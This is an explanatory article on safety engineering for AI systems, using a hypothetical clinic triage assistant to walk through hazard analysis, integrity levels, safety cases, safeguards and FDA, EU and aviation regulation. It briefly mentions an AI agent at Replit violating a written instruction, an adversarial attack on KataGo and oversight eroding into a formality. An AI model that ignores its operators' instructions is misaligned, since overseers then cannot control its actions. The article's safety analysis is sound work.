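The clinics' safety team starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the assistant could cause harm. The worst hazard is that the assistant tells someone with an emergency to stay at home. To find less obvious ones, engineers apply a list of guide words to each thing the system does. The list from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, includes "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". "More" might suggest an assistant that sends too many healthy people to hospital, and "late" one that asks a stroke patient 20 questions before it mentions an ambulance.

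Next, the team estimates how likely and how severe each hazard is. The clinics expect 100,000 conversations a year, of which 1,000 will concern emergencies. In early tests the assistant misses 4% of emergencies, which would be 40 a year. Most of those patients will get worse and seek help in time, but the team's doctors think one in 20 will die or suffer lasting injury. So

serious injuries per year = emergencies × share missed × share of misses that cause serious injury

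which is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2.

The clinics then set a target of no more than one serious injury in ten years, or 0.1 a year. By the same formula, the assistant and its safeguards together may miss only 0.2% of emergencies, or one in 500. The formula doesn't determine what the target should be. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its main safety standard defines tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" (IEC, 2022).

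To get from 4% to 0.2%, the team needs a safeguard that catches 95% of the emergencies the assistant misses. The team adds a separate program that uses fixed rules to pass a patient to a nurse if the patient mentions a warning sign such as chest pain or repeated use of an inhaler. If the rules also flag 5% of the 99,000 conversations that are not emergencies, the nurse will get about 14 unnecessary calls a day.

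The team now needs evidence that the combination works. By the rule of three, the team would need 1,500 emergencies without a miss to show a miss rate below one in 500, and the clinics see only 1,000 a year. The team could add past cases from other clinics, but doctors wrote those records, and patients leave out details that doctors include. The team therefore also has to test the assistant with members of the public.

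After the launch, staff compare hospital admissions with recent conversations to find emergencies the assistant missed. If the system just meets its target, they should find about two a year. At that rate, the chance of finding six or more in a year is less than 2%, so the clinics could agree in advance to withdraw the assistant if they find six.

### Integrity levels

The IEC's standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, grades safeguards by reliability. The standard applies to safety functions, which are actions that prevent a dangerous event or limit its consequences. In an example from the IEC overview, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Hazard analysis determines what the function has to do, and risk assessment determines how often it may fail. The standard expresses the permitted failure rate as one of four safety integrity levels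 (SILs).

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. Engineers measure failures per demand for functions that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, and failures per hour for the rest. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the two rates in separate tables, and confusing them can be dangerous. Brakes that failed once in 2,000 uses would fall within SIL 3 on the per-demand scale, but for a driver who brakes 20 times an hour, they would fail every 100 hours on average.

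The clinics could not advertise their fixed rules as SIL 1. The assistant would miss 40 emergencies a year that the rules would then have to catch, which is often enough that SIL 1 limits failures per hour rather than per demand. The rules fail on 5% of demands, which would qualify as SIL 1 on the per-demand scale. But that means two failures a year, or one every 4,380 hours, more than 20 times as often as the hourly limit allows. The rules may still meet the clinics' own target, because most missed emergencies do not end in serious injury.

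A low failure rate is also not enough to earn a level. IEC 61508 covers both random failures, such as a part wearing out, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. Britain's safety regulator studied 34 incidents and traced 44% to the specification and another 21% to design, installation or commissioning, so about two-thirds of the faults were present before the equipment entered service. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how developers specify, build, check and change a system.

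### What changes when a system learns

Many of those requirements assume that someone can write down what the software should do and check the code against it. For example, an inspector can look for the line that opens the valve at 2.6 bar. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising an emergency from a patient's own words, which is why developers use a learned system for that task. An inspector who examined the assistant's neural network would find millions of numbers and no readable rule about asthma.

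A medical AI assistant's behaviour depends on its training data. If the data contains few patients who are close to respiratory failure but can still speak in full sentences, the assistant may reassure such patients, as ChatGPT Health did. The assistant could have this fault even if the developers followed every coding rule and the code had no bugs.

Carmakers faced this problem early because a car's camera software can misread a scene even when every part is working properly. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by inadequate functions rather than by breakdowns. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk from known hazardous situations through redesign and testing, and search for unknown ones through simulation, road trials and analysis. The ring attack on KataGo was an unknown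 hazardous situation in this sense until Wang and colleagues trained their adversary.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. It covers the requirements, checks and maintenance for datasets, much as older standards do for software. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a structured safety argument and lists many topics for it to address, but does not set a minimum level of driving performance. It also calls for developers to choose measurable signs that an assumption in the argument has failed, and to monitor those signs while the product is in use.

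AMLAS, a method from the University of York, can be used in any field. It takes developers through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, developers must show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The clinics would have to show that their test data includes enough cases of severe asthma, described in the words of people who have it, and that the testers kept the test data from the people training the assistant.

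These documents help developers find gaps in their evidence, but they do not reduce the number of cases needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. There is little direct evidence that developers who follow them have fewer accidents, partly because the documents are new.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. The clinics' main claim would be that the assistant and its safeguards miss fewer than one in 500 emergencies among their adult patients.

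| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is low enough | The test cases resemble the clinics' own patients | 1,500 past emergencies without a miss |
| Patients' own descriptions are good enough | Volunteers typed their own messages | A study with members of the public |
| The fixed rules catch the assistant's misses | The rules use neither the model nor its training data | The assistant's known errors, run through the rules |
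| Updates will not raise the miss rate | Staff repeat the tests before installing any update | Test results for each version |

The middle column deserves the closest reading because fifteen hundred clean cases support the claim only if those patients resemble the clinics' patients. A developer can easily assert that they do without checking.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

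The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports this criticism. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them and that a better method can correct it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop such methods, want writers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they answered each one. A defeater for the clinics would be that whoever wrote the fixed rules had already read the test cases. Defenders also point out that a company can satisfy a checklist without thinking, whereas outside critics can examine the assumptions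 in a written argument.

The reply is reasonable, but it works only if the critics are independent and someone acts on their findings. A developer who writes both the claims and the defeaters can choose ones that are easy to answer. Leveson's advice is also compatible with a safety case, because a team can spend months trying to break a system and then use the results as evidence in the case.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

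Restricting what a system may do is often the most dependable safeguard. In UpDoc, for example, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. This description comes from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers. The model must not be able to bypass the restriction, so a written instruction, like the one Replit's agent violated, is not enough. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend for similar reasons that the model only propose actions and that separate software decide which to allow.

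Abstention is less dependable, because AI systems often fail to detect their own errors. The clinics could rely less on the assistant's confidence by referring whole groups of patients, such as pregnant patients and young children, to a nurse.

A backup is most useful when its errors differ from the main system's. Radpour cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. This is evidence of benefit, but the study did not assign patients at random, and the drop does not prove that the doctors' and the AI's mistakes were independent.

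Human approval has a mixed record, as Michigan's fraud findings showed. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to reject an output, which makes an organisation's oversight a formality. They also describe how trust can grow faster than it should. For example, after months of good answers, a nurse checks less, and serious errors are too rare to correct the habit. They suggest automating low-risk actions, requiring human confirmation for medium-risk ones and an independent check for high-risk ones. Reviewers would also explain important decisions in their own words, which is harder to do without reading the case. The paper is a perspective with no new experiments, so it does not show how many errors these measures would prevent.

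Developers can also release a system in stages. In a shadow deployment, the assistant produces advice on real cases, but nobody sees it until staff compare it with what happened. This puts no patient at risk, though it can't show how patients would respond to the advice. The clinics might then offer the assistant to 1,000 patients. About ten would have an emergency, and an assistant that misses 4% of emergencies would still catch all ten about two-thirds of the time. Small stages are therefore better at finding common faults than rare ones. They can also miss faults that depend on scale, as Summer Yue's practice inbox did.

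### The FDA

Updates to an AI system can make earlier test results obsolete, and the FDA already has a way to deal with them. Under final guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its device, then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finish it by autumn 2027 and to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images.

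The FDA's current thinking on generative AI is in a discussion paper from August 2026. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. The paper would rate each function on two scales: how independently it acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on cream for poison ivy rates low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care rates high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Patients may also need more protection than doctors because they are less able to check the output. The clinics' assistant would therefore face strict scrutiny, and the agency would also count sending everyone to hospital as a failure.

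The FDA's approach resembles the way doctors are assessed. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of safety, medical skill and performance across different patients and conditions. It would then go through what the agency calls clinical confirmation, which could range from a test on past cases to a randomised trial. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA wants to test the finished product and not only the underlying model, so a high score for the latest GPT or Claude model would not be enough to approve a triage assistant built on it.

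Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the ratings relate to the existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but recommends that the FDA refine them. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

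The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, rightly argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. But monitoring finds a dangerous error only after a patient has received the advice, and only if someone connects the advice with what happened to the patient. The approach makes more sense for frequent, mild and visible errors than for a missed emergency.

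### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, policing and employment. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy level and how it was measured. Developers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup or a plan for failing safely.

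The Act gives no figure for "appropriate". Under Recital 74, an explanatory passage, it depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both exam grading and surgery, but it makes the choice of measure very important. Only 1% of the clinics' conversations concern emergencies, so a program that told every patient there was no emergency would be 99% accurate. A buyer therefore needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of emergencies the program fails to identify.

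These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use, but triage software can also be a medical device, so the clinics' supplier would need legal advice on which date applies.

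### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers must define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that the system performs safely within it. EASA also expects them to check that their data is representative, test the system's robustness, control changes and monitor performance. For a camera that helps pilots find a runway, the domain might specify the types of runway, the weather and the angle of approach, and the developer would need images covering all of them.

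In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications that would put this approach into its rules, and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The agency expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety, which is demanding because airliners are so rarely allowed to fail. Of the three, aviation is the strictest about where a system may operate, while the FDA's paper focuses more on how people will use the output. The AI Act covers far more kinds of system and leaves most of the detail to standards.

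### How good is good enough?

People who agree on how often a system fails can still disagree about whether to allow the system. Some would accept one that is slightly better than the average person at the same job. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for this standard for driverless cars in 2017. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over time than waiting for much safer ones, because people kept dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

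Average human performance is a low standard where the average includes drunk drivers and exhausted doctors. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead uses "careful and competent" human drivers as its standard. This protects a sober driver who switches to a driverless taxi, but it is harder to apply without a crash rate for careful drivers.

Others want AI to be much safer than people. In a 2019 survey by Peng Liu and colleagues in China, respondents wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Besides fear of new technology, reasons for this higher standard include passengers' loss of control and the risk that one software fault could affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet even this standard on city streets, since it makes the cars between five and six times as safe by that measure.

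The FDA has not chosen a standard for generative AI. In a discussion paper, it suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with what would happen without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

That choice could change the clinics' decision. Suppose that patients on their own miss 15% of emergencies, a typical triage nurse misses 5%, and the assistant without its safeguards misses 4%. The assistant does better than both but far worse than the clinics' target of 0.2%. If the clinics have no nurse and wait a year for a better system, patients will miss 150 emergencies, compared with 40 if the clinics use the assistant, and by the doctors' estimate five or six more people will die or suffer lasting injury. If the clinics already have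 a good nurse, waiting does much less harm.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emergencies are asthma attacks, and the assistant misses 20 of them and 20 of the other 950. The nurse would miss 5% of each group, or 50 in total. Replacing the nurse with the assistant would reduce total misses from 50 to 40, but misses among asthma patients would rise from two or three to 20. The clinics could avoid this by sending everyone with asthma symptoms to the nurse and letting the assistant handle the rest, which would reduce total misses to 22 or 23.
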